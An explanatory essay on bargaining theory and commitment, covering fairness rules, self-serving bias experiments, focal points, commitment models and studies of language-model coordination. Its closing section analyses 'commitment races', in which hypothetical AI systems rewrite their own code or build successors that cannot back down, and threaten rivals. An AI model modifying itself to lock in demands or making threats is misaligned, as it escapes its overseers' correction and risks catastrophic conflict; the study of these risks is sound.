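| 950 | 1% | 0.095 | 9.5 |

Very destructive threats are fairly safe in equilibrium, but the equilibrium requires each side to judge the other very precisely. When *L* is 950, a party that puts the chance of its rival demanding 60 at 1.1 percent should ask for 40, and one that puts it at 0.9 percent should ask for 60. Nobody can estimate a rival's behaviour that accurately from a handful of earlier disputes. If both sides slightly underestimate the chance, they both demand 60 and clash every time, rather than one time in 10,000 as in equilibrium. Even if each side demands 60 only one time in ten, the average loss is 100 times what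 it would be in equilibrium.

A sensible party would allow for its own errors. If it asks for 40 when it could have had 60, it loses only 10, but if it asks for 60 when the other side does the same, it ends up 990 worse off than if it had given way. Both sides therefore have good reason to be cautious when a fight would be catastrophic. But if A knows that B will be cautious for this reason, A has more reason to demand 60, and B may be thinking the same about A.

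### Two ideas of a fair share

Parties often justify their demands by appealing to fairness, which would prevent clashes if they agreed on what was fair. Suppose two observatories, A and B, share 20 nights a month on a telescope. A could use all 20, but B has only enough staff for 10. Each values all the nights it uses equally, and if they can't agree, neither uses the telescope. Each night A takes beyond 10 leaves B with one fewer than the 10 it could use.

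The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that parties should choose the settlement that maximises the product of their gains. In this case that gives each observatory 10 nights, for a product of 100. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, under which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. With gains measured from what each party gets if they fail to agree, the rule is

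(A's gain) / (A's largest possible gain) = (B's gain) / (B's largest possible gain).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as many nights as B, because A could gain at most 20 nights and B at most 10. A gets about 13.3 nights and B about 6.7, which is two-thirds of what each could use. If A insists on this share and B insists on the Nash share, they demand 23.3 nights between them and the telescope goes unused.

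Neither demand is unreasonable. Both rules waste nothing, treat the parties alike and don't depend on the units each uses to measure its gains. Under Nash's rule, removing options that nobody would choose doesn't change the split. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule it can: if A could use at most 15 nights instead of 20, its share would fall from 13.3 nights to 12, even though the old split would still be possible. B could fairly ask why the number of nights A might have used should affect the split.

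A could reply that better opportunities for a party shouldn't leave it worse off, a principle that *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a paper on fair machine learning, lists as individual monotonicity. Suppose the observatories find a new schedule that gives A 16 nights and B 8, because they can observe together on four nights. They can also switch between this schedule and the old ones from month to month, so for any given number of nights for A, B can now have at least as many as before. Yet Nash's rule cuts B's share from 10 nights to 8, since 16 × 8 is more than 10 × 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also picks the new schedule, but it raises B's share from 6.7 nights to 8.

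*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that people prefer outcomes closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. That would help A and B only if each knew which rule the other had in mind, and they can't infer that about a particular opponent from a general tendency.

### Learning agents with different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when separately trained AI systems follow different principles for choosing between outcomes. In one of its games, two players each choose a concert, Bach or Stravinsky, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Bach gives the larger total, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. Tossing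 a coin gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, Nash's criterion. An impartial designer could therefore defend Bach, Stravinsky or the coin toss.

Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents in four games and then paired some of them with partners they had not trained with. The agents usually cooperated even with these new partners in two of the games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which had a single obvious way to cooperate. In the other two, which were unequal like the concert game, agents did slightly worse with a new partner that followed the same principle and much worse with one that followed a different principle.

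One of the training methods gave agents a version of tit-for-tat. Each agent worked out the best plan by its own principle, followed it, and punished partners who departed from it. In one game, the players moved around a grid collecting coins. They earned the most in total if they always took the shared coins together, but this favoured one of them. An agent whose principle also gave weight to equality would let the disadvantaged player take some coins alone. A partner that cared only about the total could treat this as cheating and punish the agent, even though the agent was following an impartial principle.

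Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable principles instead of one. Before punishing a partner, the agent checked whether the partner was following a different principle, and if so, it picked again from its own list. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists had no principle in common. But an agent willing to follow either of two principles will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Designers therefore have an incentive to give their own agent a short list and hope that the other agent's list is longer. They face the same choice between 60 and 40 as before, but now make it before the agents meet.

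These simple agents knew each other's payoffs, chose from a few principles that the researchers specified, and couldn't discuss those principles. Language models can discuss principles, but they haven't always played this kind of game well. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 in a repeated version of the concert game. People who play it many times often take turns, but GPT-4 did poorly with a partner that alternated. A later review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that coordination improved significantly with social chain-of-thought, a prompting method in which a model predicts its partner's choice before making its own.

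Neither better prediction nor building systems that faithfully serve their owners removes the conflict of interest. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that successfully aligning AI systems would not be enough to prevent catastrophic bargaining failures between them. If A's and B's owners disagree about what is fair, systems that serve them faithfully could have the same disagreement.

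### Fairness in one's own favour

People tend to find a principle more convincing when it benefits them. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Messick and Sentis told people that someone who had worked seven hours had received $25, and asked what someone who had worked ten hours should get. Equal hourly pay would mean about $35.70, and equal total pay would mean $25. People who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker answered $35.24 on average, compared with $30.29 when the other person had worked the ten hours.

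This bias can prolong a dispute. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, ran a negotiation experiment in which any delay led to a strike that was costly to both sides. Negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured themselves, and the more biased the two sides were, the longer their strikes lasted.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a remedy using a simulated lawsuit. Forty-nine pairs of business students read the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the injured plaintiff was suing for $100,000. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the plaintiff would get the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, which was $30,560. Before negotiating, the students privately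 guessed the award and could earn a reward for accuracy.

The plaintiff's guess was on average about $6,600 higher than the defendant's in the pairs that settled, and about $41,800 higher in the pairs that didn't. The researchers had asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others, and the average gap between their guesses was about $4,700, compared with about $21,800.

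A wrong guess about what a judge will decide is a mistake about what will happen if talks fail, so this experiment partly concerns the mutual overconfidence that can also lead to war. But neither side had secret evidence; both read the same pages and reached different conclusions. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes this to people evaluating information selectively. Students bargaining for course grades may not behave like experienced lawyers, though Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that trial attorneys show the bias too. Babcock and Loewenstein also found the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

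Telling people about the bias had no effect in earlier experiments with the same case. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This fits the model in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, in which one party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the model, negotiations break down because some proposers don't realise they are biased, and so presumably don't see that the other side will consider their offer unfair.

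Two sides can also keep disagreeing about what is fair after each knows what the other will do. In the 60/40 game, a party that learns the other will certainly demand 60 should settle for 40. But George Loewenstein says in Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they see as unfair. So B might leave the telescope idle even after learning that A won't accept fewer than 13.3 nights.

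It isn't clear whether AI systems share this bias. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to divide goods among several people and then gave the models the role of one of those people. In some answers the models favoured their own role, and in others they sacrificed its interests to benefit someone else.

### Focal points

In the 60/40 game, A and B could easily avoid a fight if they could also demand 50. Two demands of 50 are an equilibrium, since asking for more would cause a fight and asking for less would give something away. An even split also stands out, so each side can expect the other to think of it. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that people converge on because it stands out. Focal points are the main reason to be optimistic about avoiding miscoordination, because they can align the parties' expectations without either side having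 to prove or enforce anything.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two people who win a prize if they independently name the same number from 1 to 100. If they chose at random, they would match 1 percent of the time. People do much better because many choose numbers like 1, 50 or 100.

A shared norm can also make the two sides' demands compatible, even if it is unfair. If custom gives 60 to the older party and 40 to the younger, and both know it, neither can gain by demanding something else. Norms, precedents and obvious compromises may help explain why people settle most disputes. Babcock and colleagues cite estimates that only about 5 percent of disputes that enter the American courts reach trial. The rate is weak evidence for focal points in particular, since people in a lawsuit can also make repeated offers and save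 legal costs by settling.

Focal points are least reliable where the parties' positions differ. Stastny and colleagues note that two players in a symmetric game can always fall back on an outcome that treats them identically, such as tossing a coin. In an asymmetric game there may be no such outcome. For the observatories, two ways of splitting the time stand out, 10 nights each or two-thirds of the nights each could use. Aharon and colleagues point out that a game has no single focal point if each player finds a different outcome far more salient.

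They also compared more than 20 language models with people on multiple-choice questions where the aim was to give the same answer as someone else. The models often matched or beat people, but they did worse on questions that depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help and sometimes made them do worse. One model produced long arguments and then picked the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above.

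Those questions involved no conflict of interest. Aharon and colleagues also tested two models on a game in which two players divide disks on a board, and both lose a fifth of a disk's value if they disagree about who should get it. The larger model contested few disks and did about as well as a simple strategy that follows an obvious focal rule, giving each disk to the nearer player. More reasoning didn't improve the results here either, but a larger model did.

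Models can also coordinate because they think alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) distinguishes focal points from theories in which each agent knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way. Two such agents will make the same demand in the 60/40 game, so they should both demand 40 and get 50 each, because the only other outcome is a fight. Different models can't rely on this. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on nine coordination problems and found that an agent may adopt an arbitrary convention that other agents don't share. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 failed to coordinate for this reason.

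*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models' scores in coordination games were fairly similar, and when they played each other in bargaining games, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the total. Most pairs of demands in that range would be compatible. But a model with an average in that range can still make occasional high demands, and if a fight means a loss of 950, one high demand in a hundred is enough to change the other side's best choice.

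Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was much less stable. It fell from about 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for the later GPT-5 Mini, while Google's models became more cooperative over time. Affonso found that a model's willingness to cooperate didn't predict how much it demanded, so these shifts don't show that demands change as quickly. If they do, a party that has learned what to expect from one version of a system could be badly wrong about the next.

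## Binding oneself first: models and experiments

A party that can't predict the other side's demand may try to dictate it by binding itself to a high demand first. If the other side finds out in time, it must settle for what is left or fight. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) calls it a paradox that a bargainer gains power over an opponent by giving up some of its own freedom.

In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $19,000 he would gain $1,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. But the seller could have bound herself in the same way to accept no less than $19,000. If both do this before hearing from each other, there is no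 sale, although both would have preferred either price to no sale.

### Two contracts

The target of a threat can bind itself too. The tenant bound herself to sue for her $300 deposit by signing a contract with a charity. Suppose the landlord also signs a contract, which requires him to pay his brother-in-law $600 if he returns the deposit without a court order. If the tenant learns of this before she signs anything, she will drop the matter, because suing would cost her more than the deposit. If the landlord learns of her contract before he signs his, he will return the deposit.

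Either contract alone would make the other person back down, but if they both sign on the same day, they go to court. Returning the deposit would now cost him $900, while losing the lawsuit would cost him $800, and her contract still makes suing cheaper for her than backing down.

Schelling notes that a threat against someone who has already bound themselves can't deter them and can only make the harm to both sides certain. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm or locks. A robber who reads the sign has no reason to threaten the driver, but one who misses it may use a threat to demand something the driver can't do.

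He also thought that the fear of both sides committing themselves would discourage people from doing so. But a party has more reason to hold back when its opponent is out of reach, because news of its commitment can't stop the opponent from binding itself too. Being hard to reach can therefore be an advantage, although it also makes a clash more likely if both sides try it.

Most real commitments are less definite than a contract. Schelling describes union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour and want $2. The leaders convince their members that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less than $2, so that the leaders can't accept less without losing their jobs. Neither the leaders nor the company can be sure how angry the members would be about a lower wage.

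### Learning the cost of retreat too late

In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford built this uncertainty into the first formal model of Schelling's idea. Two parties announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the bargaining is over. If they aren't, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and then both decide at the same time whether to stick to their demands or accept the other's offer. If both stick, neither gets anything.

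In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) works through a simplified version in which two parties bargain over a prize of 100. Each party has a 20 percent chance of finding that it would lose more by backing down than the whole prize is worth, so it must stick to its demand. Otherwise, it can back down without loss. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of whatever remains.

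An even split looks safe, but it isn't stable. Suppose B demands 50 and A demands 60. A's payoffs are then as follows.

| | B can back down (80%) | B is stuck (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| **A can back down (80%)** | 55 | 50 |
| **A is stuck (20%)** | 60 | 0 |

A gets 52.8 on average, more than 50. B has the same reason to demand 60, and if both do, each gets an average of 48, because 4 percent of the time neither can back down and the whole prize is lost. Yet neither can do better by changing its demand. A party that asked for 40 would get 40, and one that asked for more than 60 would face an opponent that refused to back down even when it could.

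More generally, if each party gets stuck with probability *q*, Dutta shows that for every *q* between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which each demands a share of (1 + *q*)/2 and they fail to agree with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Crawford had found that peaceful equilibria typically exist when the chance of getting stuck is high. A party that probably can't back down has more to fear from a clash, so it has more reason to demand an amount the other side can accept.

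### When both sides know the cost of retreat

Abhinay Muthoo changed two of Crawford's assumptions in 1996. In his model, both sides know from the start how much each would lose by backing down, and the loss grows with the size of the concession. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, explains that Muthoo's game has a single equilibrium outcome, which wastes nothing. Commitment doesn't cause a fight in this model, but it gives a larger share to the party that would lose more by backing down.

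Dutta obtains a similar result with a second stage like Crawford's, and his version shows why a very high demand can fail. Suppose a party loses one extra point for every point it concedes, and A demands 90 of the 100 points. B asks for 40 instead of the remaining 10. To settle on A's terms, B would have to concede 30 points. It would receive 10 and lose 30, ending up at −20, so it would rather have no deal, which is worth 0. If A concedes 30 points instead, it receives 60 and loses 30, ending up at 30. Since that is better than no deal, A gives way.

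A has demanded so much that B cannot back down, which leaves A as the only party that can. In this example, neither party can demand more than two-thirds of the prize in equilibrium.

If A loses two points for each point it concedes and B loses one, A's equilibrium share is between 50 and 75 percent. If both losses are ten times as large, the range narrows to about 65 to 68 percent. Larger losses from retreating make the outcome easier to predict here, whereas in Crawford's model uncertainty about those losses leads to disagreement.

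In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) lets the parties make new demands in the next round if their demands clash and neither concedes, but a later agreement is worth less to both. Dutta models bargainers who know each other well as people who abandon a plan once both would gain by switching to another, and they settle immediately. Other bargainers may begin with extreme demands and soften them over time. They eventually divide the whole prize, and there is a limit to how long they can delay, but the delay makes the agreement worth less to both.

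### Attempts that may fail

Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) has the bleakest result: if binding oneself costs little and doesn't always work, rational parties will both try to take everything.

Suppose again that the prize is 100. Both parties choose at the same time whether to pay 1 to try to bind themselves to a demand or to stay flexible. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a party whose attempt fails remains flexible. Two flexible parties split the prize evenly. A flexible party that meets a bound one takes whatever the bound party leaves. If both are bound to incompatible demands, neither gets anything.

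Neither side gains by paying to bind itself to a demand of 50 or less. If it stays free, it gets 50 when the other side is also free, and it can take whatever the other side leaves when that side is bound. Each side can therefore expect that if the other tries to bind itself, it will be to a demand of more than 50.

But any two demands above 50 will clash. A demand of 60 is no safer than a demand of 100, and it brings in less if the other party turns out to be free. So a party that tries to bind itself should demand everything.

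The remaining choice is between demanding everything and staying flexible. If B demands everything and its attempt succeeds, A gets nothing whether or not A is bound. If B's attempt fails, A gets 100 if it is bound and 50 if it is free. Trying to bind itself therefore gains A 50 when its own attempt succeeds and B's fails, an average gain of 50*q*(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.5 this is 12.5, far more than the cost of 1. If B stays flexible, A gains even more by trying. Both parties therefore demand everything, and they clash with probability *q*².

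| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a clash | Average payoff to each, before the cost of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 49.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90% | 81% | 9.5 |

Each party would get 50 if neither tried. The argument only eliminates choices that do worse whatever the other side does. That method settled nothing in the 60/40 game, but here it leads both parties to demand everything, even if neither misjudges the other.

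If attempts never fail, *q*(1 − *q*) is zero, and a party that expects the other to demand everything does better to save its money and stay flexible. Three outcomes then survive: A takes everything, B takes everything, or both choose at random whether to attempt a commitment. In the last case, each party in the example would try 98 percent of the time, because an attempt that costs 1 and gains 50 against a flexible opponent breaks even if the opponent is flexible 2 percent of the time. They would clash in about 96 percent of cases. An even split doesn't survive, because a party that expected one would have no reason to pay for a commitment, and its opponent could then demand everything.

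### What the result depends on

Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, list the conditions behind the 2008 result: commitments must be irreversible, easy to attempt and uncertain to succeed, and the parties can attempt them only before negotiations begin. They study commitments that instead lapse after each round, as when delegates return home from failed talks and receive new instructions. The parties then agree immediately, and the responder to the first offer does better than the proposer, because the responder can commit to a share that the proposer would only just be willing to give.

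Dutta objects that in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a party whose attempt to commit fails has to back down, whatever the other party does. In reality, a party that finds it can retreat with little loss may still prefer to hold out, especially if it thinks the other side is about to give in. Dutta also objects that larger demands carry no penalty in the model, since the chance of failure is the same for a demand of 51 as for a demand of 100.

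The danger can disappear when the chance of success depends on the demands. Dutta studied cases in which a side's loss from retreating can take any value in a range, and both sides learn the losses almost exactly after making their demands. His example is Anna Hazare, an Indian campaigner who made demands about the contents of an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew in advance how the public would react. Large rallies and opinion polls then showed everyone that Hazare would lose far more by retreating than the government would, and the government backed down. Dutta proves that disagreement can't occur in equilibrium in such cases if both sides would lose the same amount by retreating, or if their losses are independent and likely enough to be large. A larger demand makes it harder for the opponent to concede, so both sides restrain themselves. Disagreement is possible again if retreating can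 only bring no loss or a prohibitive one.

The size of the damage also matters. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the parties lose only the prize in a clash, so a party facing a demand for everything loses nothing more by clashing. Suppose a clash would also do each side 100 points of damage, but neither can demand more than the prize. At *q* = 0.5, a party that has bound itself against a rival trying for everything averages 0, getting 100 half the time and −100 half the time. A flexible party would average 25, so staying flexible is the better reply. The game becomes a version of Chicken, in which a clash is possible but not inevitable.

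This is less reassuring if the threatener can extort more than the prize. If it can demand almost as much as the damage it threatens, giving in is hardly better for the target than fighting. The target then has little to lose by trying to bind itself, and the original argument applies again.

When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule affects whether commitments lead to waste. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal that gives them too little. There is always an equilibrium that wastes part of the prize if everyone has to agree, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough, presumably because the others can leave out a member who demands too much. A threatener and its target are like a group that needs unanimous agreement, since neither can settle without the other.

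### Pretending to be stubborn

A party may get some of the benefits of commitment without binding itself if the other side thinks it might be stubborn. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul developed this idea, known as reputational bargaining, in 2000. As in the crisis model with stubborn leaders, ordinary bargainers can imitate the few who insist on a fixed demand whatever happens.

In *Lecture 12* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) explains the mechanism with a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides keep losing something until one of them gives in. Suppose A and B have each demanded 60 of the 100. Whoever gives in gets 40, so winning is worth an extra 20. Each side loses 1 for every week of holding out. Each also has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn, meaning it will never give in.

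An ordinary party should hold out for another week if the chance that the other gives in during that week is at least 5 percent, since 5 percent of 20 is 1. In equilibrium each side gives in at about this rate, so the other has no clear reason to stop or continue. The chance that a party still holding out is stubborn rises from 5 percent at the start to 22 percent after 30 weeks, and by about week 60 every ordinary party has given in.

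Most of these disputes end much sooner, after about ten weeks on average. In ten weeks the two sides together lose 20, the whole amount they were fighting over. An ordinary party can expect to end up with 40, the same as if it had given in on the first day. In about one case in 400, both sides really are stubborn and the fight never ends.

A small difference in reputation can have a large effect. Suppose the chance of being stubborn is 5 percent for A and 1 percent for B. A would need about 60 weeks to convince B that it was stubborn, while B would need about 92 to convince A. An ordinary B knows that it would take longer, so it gives in at once about 80 percent of the time. A can then expect 56, while B can still expect only 40. Both sides might therefore want to look slightly unreasonable before any dispute begins.

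These predictions depend on stubborn parties having no attractive alternative to an agreement. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that if the parties can leave for a good enough outside option, a reputation for stubbornness may have no effect. Field evidence also fits the predictions only partly. Wolitzky reports that strikes seem to be longer and more frequent when uncertainty about private information is greater, as theories of hidden information predict. But unions and employers compromise more often than they would in a war of attrition, and one side seldom concedes completely.

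### Twelve euros

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested irreversible commitments. Pairs of participants had 12 euros to divide. The responder first set the lowest offer they would accept, and the proposer then made a single offer. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Participants played repeatedly, with a new partner each time.

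The three versions of the game differed in who could make a visible commitment before the offer.

| Who could commit | Predicted split (proposer, responder) | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12, 0 | Proposers took the larger share, and responders often rejected small offers |
| Responder only | 2, 10 | Responders committed to about half, or slightly more |
| Both, at the same time | 2, 10 | Both committed to about half |

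The predictions assume that people care only about money. A responder who can commit should insist on 10 euros, since the proposer can get 2 without a deal. The prediction is the same when both can commit, because the proposer does best to wait, see the responder's commitment and offer exactly that amount, and a commitment by the proposer could only prevent that offer.

People didn't behave like this. Responders who could commit asked for much less than 10 euros and were less aggressive than proposers were when nobody could commit. Proposers who had nothing to gain from a commitment made one anyway. These commitments rarely clashed, because both sides aimed for half. In late rounds, pairs in both commitment games earned almost all of the available money, while pairs in the game without commitments still lost a significant part of it.

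Chlaß and Miettinen consider several explanations, including simple mistakes and a dislike of unequal outcomes. They think two others fit best: people may return kind or unkind treatment, and they may care whether both sides had an equal opportunity to influence the result. Seeing the responder's commitment may also have helped, because the proposer no longer had to guess what the responder would reject.

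The experiment does not directly test Ellingsen and Miettinen's *q*² result, because commitments always succeeded and the proposer could safely wait instead. Even with selfish players, the theory predicted that every pair would reach a deal. It was wrong about the division of the money but right that commitments needn't cause fights in this game. A closer test would need two parties in the same position, each with a commitment that might fail.

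### Other laboratory tests

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders chose a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. A low penalty made the commitment only partial, because the responder could still gain by backing down. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to rule out backing down, but many responders chose a partial commitment.

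Some proposers in that experiment could also commit, and the researchers varied whether responders learned of the commitment first. This made no difference to what responders did, so they apparently didn't adjust to the risk of an impasse. Chlaß and Miettinen found that responders did change their commitments when proposers also gained the power to commit, moving closer to an even split. These findings are compatible because the first concerns information about the other side's commitment and the second concerns its ability to commit. But if people do ignore news of a commitment, binding oneself first is much less useful but no less dangerous.

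Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Steven Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's model in 2015 by adding stubborn players to a bargaining game. Ordinary participants imitated the stubborn players' demands, as the theory predicts, but they made aggressive demands more often and held out longer before agreeing than it predicts. In the 12-euro game, by contrast, people were more moderate than the theory predicted. The results may differ because the stubborn players gave participants an aggressive demand to copy, while the obvious demand in the 12-euro game was half.

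Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews older experiments by Alvin Roth and his colleagues that show how people bargain when more than one division is obvious. Two people divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 percent chance of winning that person's own prize, typically $5 for one and $20 for the other. When each person knew only their own prize, almost all pairs agreed to take 50 tickets each. When both knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize often asked for more, since 80 tickets for them and 20 for the other would give each an expected $4. The average agreement in that case was about halfway between equal tickets and equal expected winnings.

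Between 8 and 33 percent of pairs in these experiments failed to agree, although they knew exactly what they were dividing and had time to exchange messages. Pairs failed most often when both people knew enough to apply more than one rule, or when they weren't sure what the other knew. Crawford concludes that ideas of fairness help people coordinate their expectations. People also used these ideas strategically. Those with the $20 prize usually kept quiet about it if they could, which left dividing the tickets equally as the only rule both sides could apply.

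### Agents without the norm

An agent without human ideas of fairness would not necessarily fight more. In the 12-euro game, two purely selfish agents would settle on 2 and 10 if each knew that the other was selfish, and two people who both favour an even split would also settle. But a selfish responder that commits to 10 euros will clash with a proposer who favours an even split and has committed to 6, and both will do worse than they would have with a partner of their own kind.

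Agents might also arrive at an even split without any sense of fairness. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen studies strategies that spread when they earn more than others. If the size of the prize is certain, the winning strategy is to accept half or more and refuse anything less, and two agents who use it never clash. In less predictable settings, more flexible strategies tend to survive as well. This suggests that agents could learn a workable norm through selection over many small disputes, provided the disputes are similar enough to have the same obvious split. Selection would help less with a rare and very destructive threat, since agents would have few chances to learn and might not survive their mistakes.

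Bargainers do not always have one obvious equal split to aim for. Even in the 12-euro game, a proposer, who would get 2 euros without a deal, could have argued for keeping those 2 and splitting the other 10 equally, which gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5. A proposer who committed to 7 would have clashed with a responder who committed to 6. The participants seem to have avoided this because they shared a sense of which equal split counted. Separately trained agents may not share that sense, and a binding commitment would leave them no time to discover the disagreement.

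## Commitment races between advanced AI systems

In most models of commitment, the parties already face each other and the rules fix when they can commit. An AI system might be able to commit whenever it chooses, even long before it meets an opponent, by rewriting its own code or building a successor that can't back down. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this could lead to a commitment race, in which each system gains by committing before it learns the other's position.

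The argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a threat whenever it expects a better result than from resisting, even if the other side behaved badly in making the threat. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate. Among agents like this, the one whose commitment becomes known first can dictate terms to the rest. Each therefore wants to commit early, before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. If two of them commit without knowing about each other, their commitments may clash.

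In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think about the problem for a little while and then alter themselves to heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war, although both commitments were defensive. Their conflict resembles the quarrel between the two observatories, except that neither AGI can now drop its idea of a fair share.

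Kokotajlo described the claims in *The Commitment Races problem* as strong but weakly held, and did not call disastrous commitments the default outcome. In September 2020 he added that he thought the problem was one of the most important to think about.

### Would they give in?

Even an agent that cares only about consequences may refuse to give in to a threat in order to protect its reputation. Suppose a bully threatens to do 100 points of harm unless the victim gives up 30 points. If they will never meet again, the victim should give in. If giving in would invite four more demands of the same size, the victim would lose 150 points in total and should refuse. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation decides most everyday cases, such as a bully demanding a child's lunch money. His argument applies where the stakes are too high, or future dealings matter too little, for reputation to outweigh the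 immediate harm.

Some agents might also refuse on principle to give in to threats, as many people do. That wouldn't stop a race if enough others were likely to yield. Suppose A and B will eventually divide 100 points, and A is considering binding itself to demand 60. If B learns of this before binding itself, it will take 40. If B has already bound itself to demand 60, they will fight and each will lose 150. If neither binds itself, they will split the points evenly. Committing gains A 10 points if B is still free, but leaves A 190 points worse off if B is already bound, because A loses 150 when it could have taken 40. A should therefore commit if it thinks the chance that B is already bound is below 5 percent.

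Now suppose A expects B to bind itself next week unless it hears from A first. If A waits, it will end up with 40 instead of 50, so committing today gains it 20 compared with waiting. The highest risk of a fight worth taking rises to about 9.5 percent, nearly double what it was, because A fears coming second. A fight would be just as destructive as before.

Such gambles are much harder to justify when a fight would be very destructive. If each side would lose 950, the same fear raises the acceptable risk from 1 percent to only about 2 percent. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand. But he thinks some AI systems could have values or beliefs extreme enough to make the gamble look worthwhile. A system that would lose little in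 a war, or that was certain its rivals would yield, might take it.

### Who goes first

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other. Suppose the tenant signs her contract with the charity on Monday, and the landlord signs his with his brother-in-law on Thursday, before he opens her letter. She gains nothing by committing earlier, because he decides without knowing about her contract.

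A commitment can also influence someone before anyone has made it. If the landlord knows the tenant well enough to be sure that she will sign, he may return the deposit before she has signed anything. Other agents might be able to predict an AI system in much more detail by studying its code or running a copy. Suppose A works out that B, which engineers are still designing, will never accept less than 60. If A cares only about consequences, it will plan to settle for 40, so B gets the advantage of committing first before it even exists.

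Under these conditions, thinking about a rival can be a disadvantage. An agent that predicts its rivals' choices may find that one of them will insist on 60 points, and its best choice is then to give in. An agent that commits itself before making any such prediction avoids this, and any rival that later predicts its commitment has to adjust. If A commits to 60 after a moment's thought and B is clever enough to foresee it, B settles for 40, which is 10 points less than it would get from an even split.

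Kokotajlo thinks the pressure would be greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents never communicate and influence each other only by reasoning about what the other would do. Bluffing would be impossible because each agent would in effect be observing the other's thoughts. He doesn't claim to know that such bargaining will ever happen.

A commitment race of this kind requires accurate prediction, because a vague idea of how a rival might behave doesn't reveal a binding demand. An agent could make itself harder to predict, for example by making some choices at random, but then nobody would have a reason to yield to it in advance. Prediction can also help keep the peace. According to research described in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), agents that can simulate each other at a cost may start to cooperate if only distrust is stopping them. In other cases,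 simulation leaves them worse off because it makes new threats possible.

### When the news arrives too late

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda gives a simpler example that involves no prediction. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in their demands before either finishes checking, they discover the clash too late for either to undo it.

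The danger depends on how long verification takes compared with how long the AIs wait before committing. Suppose each would commit at a random moment within a period of length *T*, and verification takes a time *d*. An AI that learns of the other's demand before committing settles for 40 percent. The chance that they clash is then

1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)².

| Period in which both would commit | Chance of a clash if verification takes a day | Chance of a clash if verification takes an hour |
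|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 days | 19% | 0.8% |
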